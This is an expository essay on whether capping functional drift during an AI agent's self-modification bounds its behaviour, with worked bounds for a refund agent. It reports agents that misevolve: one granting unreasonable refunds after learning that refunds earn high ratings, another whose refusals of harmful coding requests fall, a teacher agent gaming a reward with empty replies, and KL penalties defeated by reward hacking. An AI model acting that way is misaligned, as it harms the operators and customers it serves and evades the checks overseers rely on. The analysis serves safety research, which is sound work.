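# Does bounding functional drift during self-modification bound an agent's behaviour?

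## The claim and its premises

An artificial agent self-modifies when it changes, through a procedure of its own, the components that determine how it acts. Most such agents today are programs built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text, with access to tools such as a database or a payment system. The agent may change the model's numerical weights, its prompt (the standing instructions in plain language), its stored memory or its code. One proposal for limiting these changes would require each new version to respond to the same inputs almost as its predecessor did. The claim at issue is that this requirement also bounds the agent's behaviour, so that small changes in its outputs lead to only small changes in its decisions and their consequences.

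Working systems already modify themselves in each of these ways. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists GEPA, which rewrites an agent's prompt after feedback on earlier attempts; the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also edits the agent's code; and TTRL, which updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning while the model is in use. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a saved record as self-evolution only when the agent later uses it, so a log that is never read again does not qualify.

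*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of self-modification into steps. The agent acts and receives feedback, a proposal mechanism uses the record of this to generate candidate changes, a selection rule picks one or none of them, and an update operator installs any change selected. A bound on drift applies at the selection step, where it rules out any change that would take the agent too far from its current version.

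### Parameter change, functional drift and behavioural change

"Too far" could refer to three quantities. Parameter change is the distance between the old and new weights or, for an agent that edits text, between the old and new prompt, memory or code. Functional drift is the distance between an agent's outputs on the same inputs before and after an update. Behavioural change is the change in what the deployed agent decides and causes, including how likely it is to take particular harmful actions.

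Parameters can change without functional drift. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the standard example. Permuting the hidden neurons within a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, may make the weights look drastically different, but the network still computes the same function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an early formal treatment of self-modification, mentions a more useful case, in which an agent rewrites itself to compute faster and behaves essentially as before.

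Functional drift can also occur without behavioural change. Suppose an agent gives each refund request a score between 0 and 1 and pays whenever the score exceeds 0.5. An update lowers the score for a smashed parcel from 0.9 to 0.8, but the customer gets the same refund. The decision doesn't change because the score moved by only 0.1, which is less than the decision's margin, the distance between the original score and the 0.5 threshold. That margin was 0.4.

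An agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from its past attempts into memory over three rounds, without training the underlying model. Its refusal rate on a test of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Researchers who want to limit an update therefore have reason to consider more than the change in weights. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) tracked how far a small image classifier's weights and outputs moved during training. Between successive passes through the training data, the distance in weights correlated negatively with the distance in outputs for most of the training. Benjamin and colleagues proposed limiting the change in the function directly.

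### The running example

A company runs an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. Each night the agent revises itself based on the day's conversations. It may adjust its weights, rewrite its prompt, add notes to its memory or edit the code that calls the refund system. Before the new version goes live, the company runs it and the earlier version on the same 10,000 logged requests, and accepts the update only if the distance between their outputs is below a cap. The earlier version makes an unauthorised refund, meaning one that company policy forbids, once in a million requests, or about once every fifty days at 20,000 requests a day.

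The numbers are invented, but Shao and colleagues observed a similar mechanism in a simulation. A service agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dealt with customers for 100 rounds and stored its experiences, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety risks in agents' memories, contains a related scenario in which the assistant recommends approving refunds without investigation in disputes under about 15 to 20 yuan.

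### Measuring the distance between two versions

A measurement of functional drift needs a set of inputs and a way of comparing outputs. The reference distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the company measures drift: here, the 10,000 logged requests. The deployment distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, that the agent meets in use. The fixed earlier version against which the company measures is the anchor. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, write the quantity as an average. In slightly adapted notation,

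D(new, old) = average over x of ρ(new(x), old(x)),

where x runs over the reference distribution and ρ is the chosen distance between two outputs. A stricter rule would cap ρ at every input separately, since an average can stay low while a few inputs move a long way.

A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible replies, so ρ has to compare distributions. For example, on one logged request the old version approves a refund with probability 0.70, passes the case to a human with probability 0.20 and declines with probability 0.10. The new version's probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13.

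Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With finitely many outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

Here it is half of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03, or 0.05. The probability of any event defined on these three actions, such as "approve" or "anything but approve", has therefore changed by at most five percentage points.

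KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of two probability distributions, averaged under the first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

With the new version as P and the old as Q, the sum is about 0.0069. Swapping them changes it to about 0.0066. The divergence is infinite whenever an output has some probability under P but zero probability under Q. KL divergence is popular because it is easy to estimate. The company samples replies from the new version, computes how probable each reply is under both versions, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

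Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

In the example the right-hand side is √(0.0069/2), about 0.059, a little above the true distance of 0.05. The proof is short. Let A be the event on which P exceeds Q by the most, and write p and q for its probabilities under P and Q, so that p − q is the total variation distance. Lumping all outputs into "A" and "not A" can only lower the KL divergence, so it is enough to show that

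p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)².

For fixed p, the left side minus the right side is zero at q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) never exceeds ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore does not increase as q rises to p and does not decrease beyond it, so its minimum is zero, at q = p, which proves the inequality.

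A KL divergence of 0.02 thus guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 1, which holds for any two distributions. A bound that is true but too loose to exclude anything is called vacuous.

A likelihood-ratio bound instead limits the factor by which the new agent's probability of any output can exceed the old agent's. In the example, the probability of "decline" grew by the largest factor, from 0.10 to 0.13, so the update satisfies a likelihood-ratio bound of 1.3.

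The last of the basic tools is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how far a map can stretch distances. A map has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference in its inputs. With a constant of 3, for example, inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart. The condition can also tie functional drift to parameter change. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* proves that if a model's output at every input is L-Lipschitz in the weights, the distance between two such models as functions is at most L times the distance between their weights. With L = 10, moving the weights by 0.002 moves the function by at most 0.02. A small distance between functions does not guarantee a small distance between weights, because the permuted network computes the same function as the original with different weights.

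### The argument

The claim has no canonical statement, and different papers rely on different parts of it. Set out in full, it starts from a comparison of outputs on logged inputs and ends with the conduct of a deployed agent after many updates. It needs six premises:

1. The distance used to measure drift limits the harms that matter.
2. Small changes in output mean small changes in decisions.
3. The reference inputs represent deployment.
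4. Small changes stay small over a long task.
5. Bounds on each update still bound the total change after many updates.
6. The measured function includes everything that can change.

The conclusion is that, if every update passes the drift check, the deployed agent's behaviour stays within known bounds of the anchor's behaviour.

For the company, premise one is that capping the chosen distance also usefully caps the probability of an unauthorised refund. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026), a technical report on agents that learn while they work, states the mathematical core of this premise for total variation. The average of any score between 0 and 1 shifts by at most the total variation distance. If the score is 1 when a harm happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of that harm. Other proposals use different measures, such as the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues,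 2026), which combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals into one number.

Some step always converts a model's output into the agent's action, perhaps a threshold on a score or a program that parses the text and calls the refund system. Premise two holds if that step has a modest Lipschitz constant, or if every decision has a margin wider than the drift. With a constant of 3, a drift of 0.01 in the output would change the step's result by at most 0.03. Scrivens (2026) uses similar Lipschitz reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* for a ball verifier, which accepts new weights only if they are within a set distance of a version already verified as safe.

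The third premise is that the customers who write next month will resemble those in the log, both in what they ask and in how often they ask it, and that they will not start asking for different things because the agent has changed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formally assumes part of this premise for its main analysis, namely that the distribution of user tasks is the same for every version of the harness (the prompts, tools and code around a model) that self-evolution produces.

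A logged request is a single input, but a real case may run to twenty messages. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or tokens in it, where a token is the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The agent also works in a closed loop, so its actions affect its next inputs. For example, a slightly warmer reply may prompt a bolder demand. The theorem in Zou and Donz applies to the next action given one fixed history. Premise four extends such a result from one reply to the whole conversation with the assumption that small differences at each turn leave only a small difference at the end.

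The nightly schedule makes premise five necessary. If the company measures each version against the one before it, it gets a small bound for each night, but it wants one bound on the distance from the version it launched. The usual way to combine the nightly bounds is the triangle inequality, which states that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through other points. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses this to bound policy drift, capping the KL divergence of every update in every state. The version in Zou and Donz applies Pinsker's inequality to each update and adds the results. If every update has a KL divergence of at most 0.0002 for a given history, each contributes at most 0.01 to the total variation distance, and a week of updates contributes at most 0.07.

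All of this assumes that the two functions compared are the ones customers will deal with. Shao and colleagues describe an agent by four components that can evolve: model, memory, tools and workflow. A comparison that loads the new weights but leaves out last night's memory notes measures the drift of an agent that the company does not deploy, which premise six rules out. Some measurements cover more than the weights. *Layered Mutability* (2026) compares a persistent agent's replies on security tasks, such as patch rollout and access revocation, with control replies to the same tasks after edits and changes to memory. It measures the difference by the number of character edits between the texts and the distance between their embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning.

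### Why the claim is attractive

The main appeal of a drift bound is that people can check it without knowing what good behaviour is. A conventional regression test requires some way to judge whether outputs are good. For example, the guard in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays a fixed set of cases after updates, rescores them, and fails if any earlier case has dropped by a set amount on any metric, whatever the gains elsewhere. An evaluator supplies the scores, so its errors affect the result. The company's drift check needs only two sets of outputs, so employees don't have to mark the right answer to 10,000 requests or even agree that there is one.

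The measurement can also require little data. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for their image classifiers, a few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate the distance between two functions to within a few per cent, and they noted that the examples could be unlabelled.

A cap on total variation also covers every standard of harm, including standards that nobody has written down. Zou and Donz prove that whenever an update changes the distribution of actions at all, some score between 0 and 1 gets worse on average. The cap limits how much worse any such score can get for the history in question, so the company need not list harms in advance. If months of use have shown that the anchor is acceptable, the company can also hope that some of that evidence also applies to a version that stays close to the anchor.

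A bound on functional drift would matter most where tests of good behaviour are least reliable. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a system that starts out aligned, acting as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment by fixed and unreliable metrics. Clymer and colleagues judge the hypothesis probably false for current language-model agents and leave it open for more powerful ones. If it holds, better scores on the same tests would not be enough to ensure alignment, and a limit on how far the function itself may move would have the advantage of not relying on those scores.

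## What a bound on drift proves

### One input and one update

For a single request, let Q be the old version's probability distribution over replies, and let P be the new version's. If the total variation distance between them is at most ε, then by definition no event's probability has changed by more than ε. This holds whether the update rewrote the agent's code or added one note to its memory, because the limit depends only on the two distributions.

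The average of any score g between 0 and 1 obeys the same limit. The new average minus the old one is

Σ (P(a) − Q(a)) g(a),

where a runs over the possible replies. The terms for replies that the update made less likely are negative or zero, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. Replacing g(a) with 1 in the other terms cannot lower it either. The result is the total amount by which P exceeds Q, and that is the total variation distance. The average score therefore rises by at most ε. Exchanging P and Q shows that it also falls by at most ε.

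When a quantity has a limited range, its average can change by at most that range multiplied by the total variation distance. If no refund can exceed $500, a distance of 0.01 lets the average payout on this request rise by at most $5. If refunds have no ceiling, the average payout could rise by any amount, because the update could give a small probability to a refund of any size. A company that caps only the average distance over its 10,000 logged requests also limits the average change in any harm's probability over those requests.

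### Why a bounded change can still be harmful

The limit applies equally to improvements and deteriorations. Zou and Donz's theorem is that every change in the distribution of actions worsens some score. Any such change makes some event less likely, because when an event becomes more likely, its complement becomes less likely. A score that is 1 when the less likely event happens and 0 otherwise therefore has a lower average than before. For the event whose probability fell most, the average falls by the total variation distance, so no tighter bound holds in general.

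In the earlier example, the probability of approving a refund fell from 0.70 to 0.65. A score that rewards approval falls by 0.05, and a score that rewards withholding approval rises by the same amount. Whether the update did harm depends on which score matters for that customer, and there may be no reason to care about the one that is certain to fall.

Zou and Donz conclude that no learning rate is safe for every purpose, and that a safety claim has to specify the harms it covers. They write that "a small harmful change is still harmful". The company can measure drift without listing harms, but someone deciding whether a cap of 0.01 is tight enough has to know how often a harm already occurs and how severe it is.

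### A rare harm under four caps

The old version makes an unauthorised refund once in a million requests. Assume that this rate, q = 0.000001, applies to the request in question, and let p be the new version's rate for the same request. A total variation distance of 0.01 allows p to reach q + 0.01, or 0.010001, which is about 10,000 times the old rate.

For KL divergence, sort all replies into "unauthorised refund" and "anything else". As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, sorting replies into groups can only lower the divergence. A cap of 0.0002 on KL(new‖old) therefore requires

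p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.0002.

Write p = rq, so that r is the factor by which the harm has grown. Because p and q are both tiny, the second term is almost exactly −(p − q), and dividing by q leaves

r ln r − r + 1 ≤ 200.

At r = 63 the left side is about 199, and at r = 64 it is about 203. The rate can therefore grow by a factor of about 63.

With the versions exchanged, a cap of 0.0002 on KL(old‖new) becomes

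r − 1 − ln r ≤ 200,

which allows a factor of about 206. A likelihood-ratio bound of 2 needs no such calculation. If no single reply has more than doubled in probability, then adding up all the replies that contain an unauthorised refund gives at most 2q.

| Cap on the update | Highest new rate | Multiple of the old rate | Unauthorised refunds at 20,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 10,001 in a million | about 10,000 | about 200 a day |
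| KL(old‖new) of 0.0002 | 206 in a million | about 206 | about 4 a day |
| KL(new‖old) of 0.0002 | 63 in a million | about 63 | about 5 every 4 days |
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 2 in a million | 2 | 1 every 25 days |

An update can reach each of these limits, but only if it raises the probability of every reply with an unauthorised refund by the same factor and lowers the probability of every other reply by a second common factor.

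If a company caps KL(new‖old) at 0.0002, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.01. That limit alone would allow unauthorised refunds to become 10,000 times as common, but the KL cap allows them to become at most 63 times as common. Pinsker's inequality loses most of the information in the divergence when events are rare, though it is nearly exact for small changes to events with a probability near one half.

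The four limits differ because each distance weights a rare reply differently. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, so moving 0.01 from one polite wording to another counts the same as moving 0.01 to unauthorised refunds. KL(new‖old) also depends on how improbable the reply used to be. It averages the log-ratio under the new version, so it rises as the new version uses the reply more often. KL(old‖new) averages under the old version, which almost never made such a refund, so the refund's log-ratio has almost no weight and nearly all of the divergence comes from ordinary replies that have lost probability.

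The caps differ most for an action that had zero probability under the old version. KL(new‖old) is infinite if the new version can take that action at all, so any finite cap on it rules the action out. A cap of 0.0002 on KL(old‖new) lets the action's probability rise to about 0.0002, and the total variation cap lets it rise to 0.01.

Even a cap on KL(new‖old) protects poorly against very rare events. If the old version made unauthorised refunds once in a billion requests, a cap of 0.0002 would let the rate grow by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly one in 45,000. The starting rate is a thousand times lower than in the previous example, but the permitted rate is only about three times lower. Under the likelihood-ratio bound, the permitted rate would also be a thousand times lower.

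The argument's first premise, that the chosen distance limits the harms that matter, therefore depends heavily on which distance is chosen. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles, the company would need to cap total variation at 0.000001 or KL(new‖old) at about 0.0000004. A likelihood-ratio bound of 2 gives the guarantee directly, but it is harder to check than a cap on KL divergence because it must hold for every possible reply, including replies so rare that no sample contains them.

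### Quantilizers

An agent's design can also guarantee that it satisfies a likelihood-ratio bound. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

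Let q now stand for that fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind the guarantee: a q-quantilizer chooses any action with at most 1/q times its probability in the base distribution. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(a) c(a),

where P is the quantilizer's distribution and Q is the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The inequality holds however large the costs are, so refunds need no ceiling.

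Suppose the refund agent draws replies from the old version, ranks them by the customer rating it predicts, and sends one at random from the top half. Unauthorised refunds then occur at most twice in a million requests. If it chooses from the top hundredth, the limit is 100 in a million, or two a day. The rate reaches that limit if every unauthorised refund ranks in the top hundredth. This could happen, because the simulated service agent that Shao and colleagues tested came to associate refunds with high ratings.

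The guarantee costs performance. A quantilizer gives up the best available action unless it happens to draw it, and it can never choose an action outside the base distribution. Carey makes the trade-off precise by dividing the agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward is never positive, and the base distribution loses at most k on average because of it. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

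(average explicit reward in the top fraction q) − k/q.

With k = 0.02, the hidden loss is at most 0.04 when choosing from the top half (q = 0.5) and at most 2 when choosing from the top hundredth (q = 0.01). A smaller q is worth using only if the explicit reward rises by more than the possible loss. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy with the same maximum likelihood ratio.

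The guarantee requires the implicit reward to have an upper limit. Without one, a base distribution could look acceptable on average because a few actions with huge hidden benefits offset others with huge hidden harms, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful ones. Carey proves that when the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

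Carey tested quantilizers on three games whose written rewards could be gamed, such as a walking task that rewarded leaning forward. In all three, they outperformed agents trained to maximise the written reward, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in the walking task did substantially better than plain imitation. In the pinball game, the one task that met the conditions for the guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers had learned from a finite set of recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

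MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their behaviour depends heavily on the base distribution. An agent that can change itself could score well by installing an unrestricted maximiser, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if its base distribution makes that action very unlikely.

### Updates chosen by an optimiser

The limits in the table are worst cases, and a random change to an agent's weights would be unlikely to reach one. But self-modifying agents usually keep the changes that score best, and this selection can lead to the worst case. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind about policies, the rules that assign probabilities to an agent's actions in each situation. If an agent maximises expected utility under a cap on its total variation distance from a base policy, only the actions with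 the highest expected utility become more probable. This holds even if the base policy is entirely trustworthy.

Total variation distance depends on how much probability moves and not on where it goes. An optimiser therefore does best by moving all the probability the bound allows to the highest-scoring action. If the refund agent maximises predicted ratings and an unauthorised refund has the highest predicted rating, the agent moves the full 0.01 of probability to unauthorised refunds.

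Developers of language models more often use KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a numerical reward. They then train the language model to maximise its expected reward minus a multiple of KL(new‖old). They hope this penalty will keep the model among familiar replies, where the reward model's errors are small.

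*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a reply and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on whether U is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

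Their construction starts from the old policy and a high threshold t. Let F(t) be the old policy's probability of a reward above t. The new policy raises that probability to c/t for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities above and below the threshold as they were. The rewards above the threshold all exceed t, so they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average. The KL divergence is, for large t, at most about

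(c/t) ln(1/F(t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/F(t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so this product shrinks to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the expected reward can rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily small.

Suppose that under the old policy the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for every x of at least 1, so the average reward is 1.5. An update raises the probability of rewards above ten million to one in a million. The average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.000034. If the update instead raises the probability of rewards above a hundred million to one in a million, the average rises by about 150, but the divergence is only about 0.00004. Both updates are within the company's cap of 0.0002. If rewards under the old policy had an exponential tail and an average of 1, no update within that cap could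 raise the average by more than about 0.02.

In both heavy-tailed updates the total variation distance is only about one in a million, so by the event bound the probability of any particular harm has risen by no more than that. But a selection rule would record an enormous improvement in reward even though the agent's conduct has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues show that when V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, expected reward can grow without limit while expected utility ends up no higher than the old policy's.

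The same mathematics applies to losses. If the company's possible losses on a request are heavy-tailed, as legal claims might be, an update with a tiny KL divergence can raise the expected loss without limit.

Light-tailed rewards rule out this construction, because their average can move only slightly when the divergence is small. If the error and the true utility are also independent, and utility has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes expected utility grow without limit. This result can fail without independence. In their example, the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility, but occurs only in replies of middling utility. Selecting for ever higher rewards then selects replies with large errors, and their average utility returns to zero, the average before any selection.

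To test whether current reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which means their tails were light. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy used the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35, but its reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer, more extreme rewards.

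With a heavy-tailed reward, training won't necessarily find the harmful policies, because other policies can also score highly. A bounded reward, such as a customer rating from one to five stars, prevents the problem altogether, but some rewards, such as money saved, have no obvious limit. Capping the reward can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

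### Rényi constraints

Another option is to keep the reward as it is and measure drift with a stricter distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL constraint with one on Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, this is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ P(a)^α Q(a)^(1 − α).

The formula approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α grows without limit. Its value never decreases as α rises, so the same cap at a higher α is at least as strict.

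The order-2 divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average, under the old policy, of the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. For the refund example, with replies sorted into two groups, χ² is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Capping the order-2 divergence at 0.0002 therefore keeps p − q below about 0.000014, so unauthorised refunds become at most about 15 times as common, compared with 63 times under the same cap on KL(new‖old).

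The stricter measure also excludes the updates from the heavy-tailed example. The update with a threshold of ten million multiplied the probability of extreme rewards by 10¹⁵. Its χ² is about a billion, and its order-2 divergence is about 21, which is about 100,000 times the cap.

The two constraints lead an optimiser to different policies. Under a KL constraint, the best policy multiplies each reply's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. With a heavy-tailed reward the total of these weights is infinite, so no best policy exists. Under a Rényi constraint of order α, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy gives no probability to replies below some reward threshold s. It multiplies the probability of each reply above s by a number proportional to

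(reward − s)^(1/(α − 1)).

At order 2, the weight is proportional to how far the reward exceeds the threshold. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and the weights approach equality. In the limit, the agent chooses among the replies above the threshold in the same proportions as before, as a quantilizer does.

The formal guarantee that Zhang and colleagues give concerns the rise in expected reward:

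rise ≤ C (2^(1/θ) [D_α + K]^(1/θ) + 2).

Here K depends only on α and θ, while C and θ describe how widely rewards vary under the old policy. The result assumes that the probability that a reward differs from the old average by more than x is at most 2 exp(−(x/C)^θ). This allows tails heavier than exponential when θ is below 1, but it never allows power laws, such as the 1/x³ tail in the example.

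A simpler argument covers that case at order 2 and requires only that the reward have finite variance under the old policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward changes by at most the square root of the product of χ² and that variance. The variance in the example is 0.75, so an order-2 cap of 0.0002 limits the rise in average reward to about 0.012.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also shrinks to zero as the divergence does, but the guarantee from Zhang and colleagues never falls below 2C, even when the two policies are identical. That guarantee rules out unlimited growth in reward at a fixed budget, but it does not imply that a very small drift produces a very small change.

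Both bounds apply to the reward that the agent maximises. An agent could stay within either bound and still get all of its extra reward from the reward model's errors. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, Zhang and colleagues report that higher-order constraints kept the learned reward closer to a separate measure of the intended reward than KL did.

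### When the anchor imitates a trusted policy

All of these guarantees are relative to the anchor. In language models, the anchor is often a model trained to predict human text, so it only imitates the people whose conduct developers trust. Cohen and colleagues examine whether an agent that stays close to this imitation also stays close to the people being imitated.

KL divergence gives no such assurance, because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the company's human staff never make unauthorised refunds, and a model trained on their work makes one in every 10,000 requests. KL(staff‖model) is about 0.0001. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but at 20,000 requests a day it makes two unauthorised refunds a day. KL(agent‖staff) is infinite because the staff never make such refunds.

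Training by prediction tends to produce this gap. The usual training objective keeps KL(trusted‖imitation) small, which corresponds to the row for KL(old‖new) in the table. It penalises the imitation heavily for ruling out something people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. Total variation does satisfy the triangle inequality, so small total variation distances from agent to imitation and from imitation to staff would still limit the refund rate, though with the same weakness for rare harms described above.

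Cohen and colleagues then prove a more troubling result about an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any program that predicts the trusted people well can be extended with an instruction to pursue maximum reward after some simple event that has never happened before. Until the event occurs, the longer program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of past data can distinguish the two. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the longer programs must receive at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.

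An agent that starts pursuing maximum reward after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. This bound does not grow with how long the agent then acts, and it applies even if the trusted people would never behave that way. More training data helps very little, because there are still simple events that have never happened before.

To test whether a real model shows a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone, and its KL divergence from the base policy over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20, depending on the run. With the limit of 20, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent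 empty replies too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward.

The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the base model also predicted more empty replies, so sending them used little of the budget. With the smaller budget, the agent sent empty replies less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the agent with the larger budget in 88.7% of cases, and to the agent with the smaller budget in 84.7%.

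A budget of 10 is already very loose for a single event, because it allows an agent to do with certainty anything that the base policy does with probability e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that the agent was probably further from the human data than from the model trained on it. The experiment supports the narrow claim that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the theory concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and the silent policy's simplicity did not result from its being optimal.

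They propose a more cautious anchor, a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the trusted people do. The ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the imitator's is then at least as large as the ratio of the agent's to the trusted people's, so a cap on KL(agent‖imitator) also caps KL(agent‖trusted).

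Where the plausible models disagree, the lowest probabilities they give each action add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks for help instead of acting. In theory these requests become rare over time, but Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator and have not tested it in an experiment.

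## From outputs to decisions

If the total variation distance between two versions' replies is at most ε, it remains at most ε after any fixed processing of those replies. Suppose the same program reads both versions' replies and calls the refund system. The probability that the program pays is the total probability of the replies that trigger a payment, so it also changes by at most ε. The argument's second premise, that small changes in output mean small changes in decisions, matters when the company measures drift on something else, such as a score that the agent computes before deciding or the wording of a command. A further step turns the score or command into a decision and may magnify small differences.

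If the step from output to decision has Lipschitz constant L, a drift of e in the output changes the decision by at most L × e. For example, an agent might score each claim from 0 to 1 and refund that fraction of a $200 purchase. Here L is $200 per unit of score, so a drift of 0.01 in the score changes the refund by at most $2.

### Thresholds and ties

Many decisions are all or nothing. An agent that pays a claim in full whenever its score exceeds 0.5 will refuse a claim at 0.499 and approve one at 0.501. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a change of 0.002 in the score changes the decision by 1, which is 500 times as much. Between 0.49999 and 0.50001, the ratio is 50,000. Scores on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L bounds this ratio.

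A rule that picks the highest-scoring option has the same problem near a tie. If "approve" scores 0.501 and "decline" scores 0.499, moving each by 0.002 can reverse the decision. Language models follow this rule at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable next token (greedy decoding).

Any deterministic rule for choosing between two outcomes has this problem if it uses both. If the agent refuses at one score and pays at another, some point between them has both refusals and payments arbitrarily close to it. The company can still justify the premise by showing that few requests fall near such a point, or by having the agent decide at random, with a probability of paying that changes gradually with the score.

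### Keeping a margin

An update flips a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold of 0.5. If no score moves by more than e, only requests whose old scores were within e of 0.5 can flip, and those scores lie in an interval of length 2e. Suppose the density of scores there is at most 4, so an interval of width w contains at most a fraction 4w of all requests. Then at most a fraction 8e of decisions can flip. With e = 0.01, the limit is 8%, or 1,600 of the company's 20,000 daily requests. An update can reach this limit only if it lowers the scores just above the threshold and raises those just below it. Lowering every score by 0.01 would flip at most 4%.

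This calculation requires a cap on the drift of each request, but the company caps only the average. All the permitted drift could therefore fall on the scores nearest the threshold. Flipping every decision whose score is within m of 0.5 affects a fraction 8m of requests and adds about 4m² to the average drift. A cap of 0.01 on average drift allows m = 0.05, so 40% of decisions could flip.

With more than two options, the highest-scoring one stays highest if it leads the runner-up by more than 2e, because the update can lower its score by at most e and raise the runner-up's by at most e.

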